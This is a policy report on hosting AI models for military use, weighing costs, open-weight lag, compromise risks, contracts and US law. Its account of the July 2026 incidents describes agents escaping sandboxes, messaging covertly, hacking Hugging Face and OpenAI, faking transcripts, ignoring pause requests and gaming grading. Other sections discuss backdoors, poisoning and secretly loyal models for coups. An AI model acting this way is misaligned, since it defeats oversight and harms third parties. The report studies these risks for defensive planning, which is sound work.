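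| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, staff and facilities | Included | $893 | $893 |
| Repair work | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

The local model was 40 percent cheaper with shared chips and 44 percent more expensive with reserved ones. It breaks even when the developer pays for about 405 of the 672 hours, so whether it saves money depends mainly on how much other people use the chips.

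Classified work limits how widely chips can be shared. A military cannot lend idle chips on its Secret network to users on an unclassified one, so it may have to buy enough for each network's busiest hour and leave many idle at night. The local model also needed 40.5 more hours of repair work, which would cancel the savings from shared chips if labor cost about $132 an hour. An American engineer with a security clearance may well cost an employer that much.

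The comparison is weak evidence about the models. The only developer was one of the paper's three authors, the two periods involved different tasks and different coding software, and the compression may have made GLM worse. Hosted prices on a government cloud may also differ from the public list prices Peng and colleagues used. The method is still useful because a buyer who compares only the price of chips with the price of an API will miss the cost of repair work and idle hours.

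### How far behind are open weights?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. It measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks.

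Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The closed-model laboratories may have had private models at these levels sooner, so the true gap could be wider.

Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar military tasks.

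The gap also matters more for some jobs than others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but that only closed models can so far handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. An officer who wants forty pages summarized may notice little difference, while a team that wants an agent to work through a large software project probably will notice one.

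A fixed copy's lag also grows over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. If approval took eight weeks, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil, military users would start 231 days behind. After six months without a replacement, they would be more than 400 days behind. Users of a hosted closed model with the same approval delay would start about 56 days behind.

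Frequent replacement would reduce the lag, but each new model needs testing, and the agency may have to redo its prompts and fine-tuning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main tester of AI models, took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it (CAISI, 2026). A military would need more time to test the model on its own tasks and search it for backdoors. Replacing a model once or twice a year seems a reasonable compromise for routine work, with earlier changes when a new version fixes a serious fault or does something users badly need.

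### Chinese weights or weaker American ones

A government that runs a Chinese model on its own server, instead of using the Chinese company's service, keeps its prompts from reaching that company, but the model's training is still a concern. CAISI found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security, and warned that their security flaws and censorship could pose risks to national security.

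Later results are more mixed. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A logistics office working in English might never notice the censorship, but an intelligence analyst who asked in Chinese about the Communist Party would be using the model where it is least reliable.

GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which was six months older, and found it potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had tested. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. A military might not mind, since it could change the safeguards anyway.

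A model's overall score can hide a large gap in one skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that British and American government testers gave it 32.2 percent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models. That result is from July and does not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a cyber unit that chose a model by its overall rank could get one that is much weaker at cyberattacks than it expected.

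An article in Just Security proposes the same tests for all models, whatever their origin, and argues that no Chinese model would come close to passing. This is a sensible way to judge vulnerability to jailbreaks and hijacking, which testers can measure. It works less well for hidden behavior, since no available scan can rule out a carefully hidden backdoor. American weights can contain one too, but the US military has more reason to fear a Chinese developer because it cannot question or sue the developer, and Beijing may be able to pressure it.

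For classified analysis, American weights are probably worth an extra three months of lag. Chinese weights are easier to justify on an isolated machine, for work that people can check, such as code that engineers will review. The choice was harder before Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, and it will be harder again if American companies stop publishing strong models.

### Does national security work require open weights?

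Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights are the best tool for sovereign control. A government that holds them does not depend on a vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff, and no vendor can take them away.

Classified work does not require open weights. Maven has used the closed models Claude, ChatGPT and Grok on classified networks, and Los Alamos uses o3, which is also closed. A government also does not need open weights to prevent a sudden withdrawal, because a vendor cannot switch off a delivered copy that it cannot reach.

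Grogan's argument about policy is stronger. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over limits on use, and some open models come with almost none. GLM-5.2, for example, has the permissive MIT license. An agency that had downloaded such a model would have had no usage terms to negotiate and could have trained away refusals it disliked.

A government holding the weights would still have depended on the maker for the next version, and a company can stop publishing its weights at any time. Grogan acknowledges that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions, which makes them an awkward basis for American sovereignty. He also describes open models as equal to commercial ones for most tasks, which is roughly right for short tasks but wrong for the longest ones.

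A government that uses open weights still has to find its own cleared engineers to run the servers, install patches and test replacement models. CamoGPT's team of eight managed this, but with models that were older and probably much smaller than those now leading the open-weight rankings.

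## Which arrangement creates the larger single point of compromise?

A single point of compromise is a component whose corruption affects every user who depends on it. A vendor-hosted service is the larger one for most kinds of tampering, because an attacker who controls its servers can reach every user at their next request. With separate government copies, a compromise is more likely to occur somewhere, but each one usually affects fewer people. A fault in the weights reaches users under either arrangement.

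### Where a compromise can start

An attacker who can alter the training data, or the software that scores a model's answers during training, can put a fault into the weights before any customer has them. Every customer who uses that version gets the fault, whether the vendor hosts the model or hands over a copy. The attack is slow because months may pass before the vendor releases the version, and longer before a backdoor's trigger appears. The vendor's staff have the first chance to catch the fault, and the government's testers have another if they test the version before accepting it.

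An attacker on the vendor's servers works much faster, because they can rewrite the system prompt, turn off a filter or send requests to different weights, and the change applies from the next request. GenAI.mil has at least 1.7 million users, but three suppliers serve them, so an intruder at OpenAI would not affect somebody who uses only Gemini. Only the vendor can repair the service. The government can block it at its own network boundary, as several agencies did with Claude in 2026, but its users then have no model.

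The update channel is the path a new version takes from the vendor's training computers to the machine that serves users. It may include a build system, a download site and a disk carried by a technician. An attacker who swaps the file along the way leaves the vendor's original untouched, so the vendor may not notice. With a hosted service, the whole path can lie inside one company, and a swapped version could reach every user within a day. A government-held copy takes a longer path and more people handle the file, but the government can compare hashes before installing it. That check can still fail if, for example, the attacker has stolen the vendor's signing key.

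A government copy can also be compromised on its own. An administrator can edit the prompt, or an intruder can exploit an unpatched flaw in the inference software. Users at that site get the corrupted model at once, but it does not reach other sites as long as they have separate administrators and machines. The vendor cannot see the problem, so the site's own staff have to catch it. There may be few of them, as with CamoGPT, which eight people ran for 75,000 users.

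A model can also do damage without an attacker. Training sometimes gives it aims its developer did not intend (misalignment), and every copy of the weights then shares those aims.

| Where it starts | How many users it affects | How soon | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training process | Everybody who gets that version, hosted or copied | After release, or when a trigger appears | The vendor's staff, then government testers |
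| Vendor's servers | Everybody on the hosted service | At the next request | The vendor; the government can only cut off access |
| Update channel | Everybody on a hosted service, or each site that installs the file | Within a day if hosted; at the next installation for a copy | Whoever checks the hashes and guards the signing key |
| One government copy | Users at that site | At once | The site's administrators and security staff |
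| The model's own aims | Potentially everybody who uses those weights | When circumstances bring out the behavior | Whoever monitors the model and can shut it down |

### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody has published reliable probabilities for these events, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that a military can either use one hosted service or run ten copies of the same model at ten sites, and that over one year:

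- a fault enters the weights at their origin, in training, with a probability of 1 percent;
- somebody corrupts the vendor's servers with a probability of 2 percent;
- somebody corrupts any given government copy with a probability of 3 percent, independently of the other nine;
- the government's acceptance tests, which it runs only on its own copies, catch half of the origin faults.

The hosted service fails if either the origin or the servers fail:

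1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.030

All ten copies fail together if an origin fault gets past the tests, or if ten separate corruptions happen in the same year:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.03¹⁰) ≈ 0.005

The second term is less than one in a quadrillion, so nearly all of the risk of losing every copy comes from training. The chance that at least one copy fails is much higher:

1 − (0.995 × 0.97¹⁰) ≈ 0.27

A complete failure is therefore about six times as likely with the hosted service, and at least one failure is about nine times as likely with the copies. An individual officer's chance of having a corrupt model is nearly the same in both cases, at 3.0 percent on the hosted service and 3.5 percent at a government site.

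Whether using more sites makes compromise easier or harder depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who wants to read secret prompts may need to breach only one site if several hold the same material, so ten sites give the spy ten chances. An enemy who wants to mislead a whole force on the first day of a war has to corrupt all ten.

Many harms lie between those two. A few healthy sites can take over the work of one that has failed, but nobody can take over the work of all ten. One crude way to represent this is to let the harm grow with the square of the number of sites affected. The expected harm is then

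hosted: 0.0298 × 10² ≈ 3.0

copies: (0.005 × 10²) + (0.995 × 0.381) ≈ 0.9

where 0.381 is the average squared number of failures among ten independent copies. On that measure the hosted service is more than three times as dangerous, although its average user is slightly safer.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Hosted service fails | All ten copies fail | At least one copy fails |
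| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 3.0% | 0.5% | 26.6% |
| A shared team accounts for 1 point of each copy's 3% risk | 3.0% | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| A shared team accounts for the whole 3% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| The government also pins and tests the hosted version | 2.5% | 0.5% | 26.6% |
| The tests catch no origin faults | 3.0% | 1.0% | 27.0% |

Shared administrators affect the comparison most. If one team can log in to all ten sites, and every corruption comes through that team, the ten copies are as much a single point of compromise as the hosted service and slightly more likely to fail completely. Real sites would probably fall between this case and full independence. They may have different local staff but share a login system, a contractor and inference software with the same unpatched flaws. A government that looks only at the number of copies will therefore overestimate its safety.

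Testing a pinned hosted version as thoroughly as a government-held copy is less helpful. It removes half a percentage point of the hosted service's risk, but the 2 percent from the vendor's servers remains because the model can be corrupted there the day after the test.

The advantage of holding copies shrinks when the main danger is a fault at the origin. If the chance of an origin fault were 5 percent and the tests caught none, the hosted service would fail in 6.9 percent of cases and all ten copies would fail in 5 percent. The government's lawyers in the Anthropic case feared this kind of fault. A military that shares their fear gains fairly little by moving the same weights to its own computers.

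### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers and then into OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. For the test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It was also not running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

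The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, a package store hosted by OpenAI. Agents used it to install software, and it could reach the internet. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task started leaving messages there in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the episode for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents used Artifactory this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

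The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials left exposed on the internet to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

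Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so the agents had broken into part of many users' update channel. The company found no sign that anybody had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents were looking for clues about a test, but another intruder might have tried to use similar access to replace a popular weights file. An agency that downloaded both the file and its hash from the site could then have received a fake file and a hash that matched it.

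In the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which began on July 9, one agent exploited Artifactory to store its own container image (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run) under the name of a trusted one. The next computer to request the trusted image could have run the agent's code instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A poisoned model update could work the same way, with an approved name pointing to a different file.

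On July 19, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to take full control of the machine running their software. In a separate test that day, agents running another unreleased model found a signing key and other material left over from the earlier attacks, used them to forge administrator credentials, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. They also obtained credentials for systems that stored OpenAI's secrets, managed access to its cloud and built software for the sandboxes. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later OpenAI account in which five agents ran commands on research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

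OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner. An internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been broken into, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' link to the attack until July 20, after another alert.

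The evidence is better for the attack on Hugging Face than for the one on OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues saw more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, but the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was outside their remit, so that part relies on the company's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set those limits itself. OpenAI could also redact the researchers' report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

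The incident is good evidence that an AI company's research network can have serious security flaws, and that the company can take many days to understand an attack under way inside it. But OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, so the incident does little to show that an intruder could have corrupted the servers behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT Mil did not open until six weeks later.

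Research computers matter to military customers because new models come from them. The model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some cheating, including a case where an agent broke into the place where a hidden reference program was stored, copied the program and received a high score. A security weakness had helped to shape the weights. OpenAI never planned to release this model, but a public model trained on the same computers could develop similar habits, which would then be present in every hosted service and government copy.

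This weakens the calculation's assumption that the vendor's servers and the origin of the weights are separate risks. If half of all intrusions at the vendor also corrupted the next set of weights, the chance of losing all ten copies would rise from 0.5 percent to about 1 percent. The chance of losing the hosted service would stay at 3 percent, because that figure already includes those intrusions.

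### A model with bad aims of its own

Identical weights compute the same probabilities from the same text, so copies of a misaligned model are not independent safeguards. A model that tends to cheat when it cannot finish a task will tend to cheat at every site where someone gives it an impossible one.

The July tests show this pattern, since agents in many separate sandboxes responded to the same kind of frustration with the same behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

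But the copies did not all act alike. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, and some agents that found it refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical. The copies behave differently because of chance and because their tasks differ. A military should not expect every copy of a misaligned model to misbehave on the same day, unless a common event, such as the outbreak of a war, leads users everywhere to make similar requests.

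Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI reports that the institute began a hacking evaluation on July 25, using controlled networks it had built to imitate real ones. Models from OpenAI and another company sometimes went beyond the scope of the test.

Freezing the weights stops anyone from adding faults later, but it also preserves existing ones. After July, OpenAI expanded the training that teaches its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Users of a hosted service benefit when the vendor moves them to a newer version. A government that froze a copy in June keeps the old behavior until it installs a replacement.

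Isolation has a similar drawback. OpenAI identified what had gone wrong by reviewing records of millions of model runs. If a copy on an air-gapped network behaved the same way, OpenAI would have no records to review, and the government would have to notice the problem with its own monitors. Such monitoring can be valuable, as OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

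Records can also mislead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make one command look like another in their transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful fakery, all of it small-scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may describe different records. Either way, a government that relies on a transcript from inside the agent's environment could misread what the agent did.

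An air gap still limits how far an agent can go. The July agents reached Hugging Face through Artifactory's internet connection, a route that would not exist on an air-gapped network. They could still have attacked other machines on the same network, as they did inside OpenAI on July 19, and on SIPRNet those machines hold classified data.

A government that takes only the weights may also lose much of what keeps a model well behaved. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt instead of the lighter research setup. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. If it is roughly right, a model that behaves well as a commercial service could behave much worse on a government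 server with a short, generic prompt. The government would then need the vendor's safety stack as well as its weights, or a good safety stack of its own.

Central hosting makes it easier to stop a misaligned model everywhere, but OpenAI's experience in July shows that this can still take days. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of July 19. By July 23 it believed that it had shut down all work with that family of models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one remaining saved version, even though it had run every copy itself.

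OpenAI has since built a faster central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to realize that an order is necessary, which accounted for most of OpenAI's delay in July.

A halt across ten government sites depends on ten groups of people. If each has a 90 percent chance of shutting its copy down within an hour, which is another invented number, the chance that all ten have done so is

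0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A central switch would avoid that problem, but whoever controlled it could also cut off every user by mistake or on purpose.

American politicians want protection from a vendor's ability to disable its AI models, but they also want to use that ability. In March 2026, the Pentagon treated the possibility that Anthropic could disable Claude as a threat to military operations. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. Developers could not use those means on a copy running on an air-gapped network.

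### Secretly loyal military AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a model that somebody has deliberately made loyal to one person. The paper argues that a coup is normally difficult because the plotter needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems take over enough of those people's jobs, the plotter needs only the systems to obey.

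There are two main ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup. A head of state could openly deploy systems that follow only their orders, or the head of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that would pass the military's tests and act on the loyalty only once in service. Neither would have to control every unit, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access to the most advanced AI would make both plans easier. The company head could use it to hide the loyalty, and the head of state could use it to work out which systems would help the coup.

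A later forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, focuses on hacking, which Davidson and colleagues also discuss. Once armed forces use many fully autonomous systems, a skilled enough attacker could disable some and seize others at the same time. The post connects this danger to Anthropic's Mythos model. In the July incidents, agents that no human was directing broke into a company's production servers, which makes the hacking more believable. Taking control of weapons on a defended military network would presumably be much harder.

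If a fraction of the force is enough for a coup, spreading models across ten sites looks less safe than before. A hacker might need only one site, and in the invented example at least one fails 27 percent of the time. But the plotter also has to stop everyone else from intervening, and the other nine sites would still have sound models. This protection disappears if the loyalty comes from training, because all ten sites run the same weights. Separate sites therefore protect against hackers and local plotters but do very little against the developer.

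One objection is that today's military models could not carry out such a coup. GenAI.mil's models mostly help with office work, and Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. A secretly loyal chatbot could do serious harm by slanting an intelligence summary, but it could not occupy a capital. This is a good reason not to expect such a coup soon, but it carries less weight for the period the argument is about, when armies may have replaced many soldiers with machines.

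A plotter would also struggle to keep the plan secret, because many people at an AI company handle the training data, run the tests and read the results, and one of them might talk. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a chief executive could partly avoid this by having AI systems do the work instead. Davidson also studies how fast AI could advance (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025), which matters here because the more of a company's research AI does, the fewer people could reveal the plan.

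A secret loyalty would also have to survive later training and then work the first time, in a situation the plotter could not openly rehearse. The July agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause, and in a few cases acted to stop other agents from moving private data. Nobody had trained them to serve a common master, so a deliberate attempt might produce better coordination, but a plotter who needed thousands of copies to obey at once would still be taking a large risk.

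The safer arrangement also depends on who is plotting the coup. If it is a company's chief executive, the government is safer holding the weights, because it can at least search them for hidden behavior, even if the search is unreliable. If it is a head of state, vendor hosting is safer, because the vendor can watch how its model is used and the model can refuse some orders, while a government that holds open weights can remove both obstacles.

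## Which contracts and designs limit the damage?

A military can limit the damage from a bad model or an unreliable vendor by controlling updates, keeping alternatives ready and recording what each model did. Each measure protects against only some failures. A second vendor helps if the first one withdraws its model, but does little when an officer believes a wrong answer. American law requires few of these measures so far, and the main federal guidance on buying AI does not cover classified systems.

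### The Pentagon's case for several models

In September 2026, Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its falling-out with Anthropic. He argued that AI companies overtake one another every month or even every week, so troops with a single supplier could be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. "So the number one idea is to get multiple models," he said, as Vincent reported.

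Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He wrote the government's case against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though the reports they cite on how hard Claude is to remove date from March.

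His argument is mainly about quality, but a second vendor also protects against one company withdrawing, going bankrupt or having an intruder on its servers. Each extra vendor, like each extra government site, makes it less likely that all of them fail at once but more likely that at least one fails.

The protection gained from using several vendors depends on how separate they are. Maven's ChatGPT and Grok come from rival companies, but users reach both through Palantir's platform, so a fault in that platform could cut off or corrupt both. Two models may also run on the same company's cloud or use the same unpatched inference software. A buyer who wants independent suppliers needs to check who hosts each model as well as who made it.

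### Do models from different makers make the same mistakes?

A second model could also check the first one's answers. That works only if the two tend to make different mistakes, and research suggests they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Buying both models would have given a buyer almost no variety in errors.

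An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looks at 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had guessed at random, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the exam.

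*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. The study is small and exploratory, and at least one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

These studies tested older models on exam questions, so they are only a rough guide to how today's models would do on military tasks. But better models may not solve the problem, because the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike.

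An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, and that an officer accepts an answer only when they agree. The chance that they agree on a wrong answer is

P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, if the first is) × P(same answer, if both are wrong)

When one model checks another, an error gets through if both give the same wrong answer. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and each question has three equally likely wrong answers, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.3 percent. If the second model is instead wrong half the time when the first is, and they then give the same answer 60 percent of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3 percent. The check still helps, but it misses nine times as many errors.

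Shared mistakes matter less if the worry is sabotage by one vendor. A backdoor planted at OpenAI would not appear in Gemini, so a sudden disagreement between the two companies' models could expose it. Poisoned web pages could affect several vendors' models, because companies may collect the same pages for training. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a crude backdoor.

### Controls on updates

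Version pinning and the right to roll back a bad update both depend on the vendor keeping the old version available.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. Its draft contract clause from March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would require a vendor to make a reasonable effort to offer a new major version of an AI system alongside the old one for at least 30 days before retiring it. For a minor version, the overlap would be 15 days. GSA kept these periods in a revised draft in June, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

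Keeping the old version for 30 days after a new release would be too short for GenAI.mil at its recent pace. Its users waited about eight weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a vendor that retired the old version after 30 days could leave them without a model for almost four weeks. Six months would be safer, and is roughly the time the Pentagon needed to replace Claude, but the vendor would presumably charge for running two versions.

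Pinning a model version also keeps its old faults, and rolling back does not correct documents that a bad version already helped write. Staff can find those documents only if the logs record which version produced each answer.

Staged release works well against flaws that appear often, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably pass through every stage. The military could reduce the risk a little by releasing new versions first to groups where a mistake would do the least harm, so that a training school gets them before the people who order ammunition.

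If updates need approval from two parties, no person or company can change a model alone. The vendor and the government each sign an approved file with their own digital key, and the server rejects any file without both signatures. Under this rule, the employee who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have needed somebody outside xAI to agree. The rule has to cover not only weights but also prompts, filters and routing settings, which are the quickest to change. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the government would also need proof that the machines enforce the rule, which confidential computing might provide.

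Requiring both the vendor and the government to approve changes does not stop a backdoor that neither can detect, and it lets either one block an urgent fix. One compromise would be to let the vendor tighten a filter immediately in an emergency, but have the change lapse after a few days unless the government confirms it.

GSA's June draft is weaker than that because the notice it requires would give an agency time to object to a change, but not the power to refuse it. Vendors would have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, such as replacing a model, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). If an unplanned change may make a model less safe or less truthful, the vendor would have to give notice as soon as practicable.

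### Wei and Shu's design

Wei and Shu would put the government's own software between its users and every vendor's model, and use it to exercise their six kinds of control:

- Policy: which kinds of output may inform which military actions.
- Routing: which model or human reviewer handles each task, and what happens if a model is unavailable.
- Versions: when to pin, upgrade, replace or roll back a model.
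- Constraints: what the system refuses to do, and when it must pass a case to somebody more senior.
- Audit: what the system logs, and who can review it.
- Final action: who must approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

A request would first get a label showing where its data came from. One or more models would then produce an analysis in a common format, so that other military software would not depend on one vendor's quirks. The government's software would check the analysis against its own rules and send it to a human reviewer. Only an authorized person could turn it into an order. A log would record the model, its version, the prompt and each human decision.

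Wei and Shu designed this to address five ways a supplier can gain influence without meaning harm. The supplier can build its own restrictions into the model, change versions, threaten to withdraw, or keep the customer from seeing why the model refused something. The customer's staff may also gradually adapt their work to whatever the model does well.

Wei and Shu's design is still a concept, and they have not tested it. They withhold its internal methods as trade secrets, which makes it harder for anyone else to test. They say future research should develop ways to measure how well a system copes with a change of vendor.

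The routing software is also a single point of compromise. An intruder who controlled it could read or rewrite every request to every vendor, which is more than an intruder at any one vendor could do. Wei and Shu's list of threats covers suppliers but not this one. A government that builds such software should therefore apply the two-approval rule to its own administrators and keep the logs on a separate machine.

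Two models can behave differently even if they use a common format. A prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with Grok, and staff have to find that out by testing. The design would still be useful for logging and for switching vendors quickly, but only the human reviewer could catch a subtly wrong answer.

### Escrow and rehearsed fallbacks

Under an escrow agreement, a vendor leaves a copy of the weights with a third party, who gives it to the government if a stated event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software companies have long made similar arrangements for source code. No public military contract for a language model appears to include an escrow agreement. GSA's June draft would not help an agency that wanted one, because it expressly lets contractors withhold their model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*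 (2026).

The two sides would have to agree on which events release the weights to the government. A vendor might agree to release them if it goes bankrupt or ends the product line. It is much less likely to agree to release them in a dispute over permitted uses, because the government could then obtain the weights by demanding a use that the vendor had refused. But the Pentagon stopped using Claude because of that kind of dispute.

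An escrow copy of the model weights is one more copy to guard, and it is of little use without people and machines ready to run it. A copy in an enclave that the vendor cannot reach gives much of the same protection and is already running.

Staff need to practice using the fallback, whatever it is. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. A drill would answer that question better than a written plan. A headquarters could switch off its main model for a day and measure how much work people finish with another vendor's model, an open-weight model on government computers, or no model at all.

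Rehearsals take working time, and a spare model needs computing power that the Pentagon says is already scarce. Both help staff cope with an outage or a known compromise, but nobody will switch to the spare if the main model is giving bad answers that look normal.

### What the rules require

Some of the firmest rules apply more fully to civilian agencies than to the military. Federal agencies that buy AI must follow *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending. It requires contracts to let agencies test systems regularly and to include terms that keep the cost of changing vendors down. It only encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to roll it back if it falls short.

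The memorandum does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system, which almost certainly excludes Maven and the other classified deployments. GenAI.mil's status is less clear, because IL5 covers some unclassified national security systems as well as ordinary controlled information. The memorandum also applies only to contracts solicited from the end of September 2025 onward, and to later renewals, so it would not have covered the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements at first.

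GSA's clause would add notice periods and testing rights, but GSA published the June version only to collect comments. The clause would apply to Pentagon purchases only when they are made through GSA.

Congress put binding duties on the Pentagon in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defense policy law enacted on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems and until August 31, 2026 to report on threats and safeguards, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1533 required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish a department-wide framework with testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

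Section 1513 is the provision most likely to bind vendors. It directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and then write it into its contracting rules, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. Companies that develop or host AI for the military would have to comply, but only once those rules exist.

Congress was more cautious about dependence on vendors. Section 6602 tells the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms that reduce this dependence, but does not require anyone to use them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Section 1654 goes further by restricting subscription models in missile defense, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a secondhand source. Neither section appears to require a second vendor, a right to roll back or a rehearsed fallback.

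The 2027 act might add more. By October 15, 2026, the House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly, which could leave less time for testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants contractors to justify any restrictions on technical data, but its summary does not specify whether technical data would include model weights.

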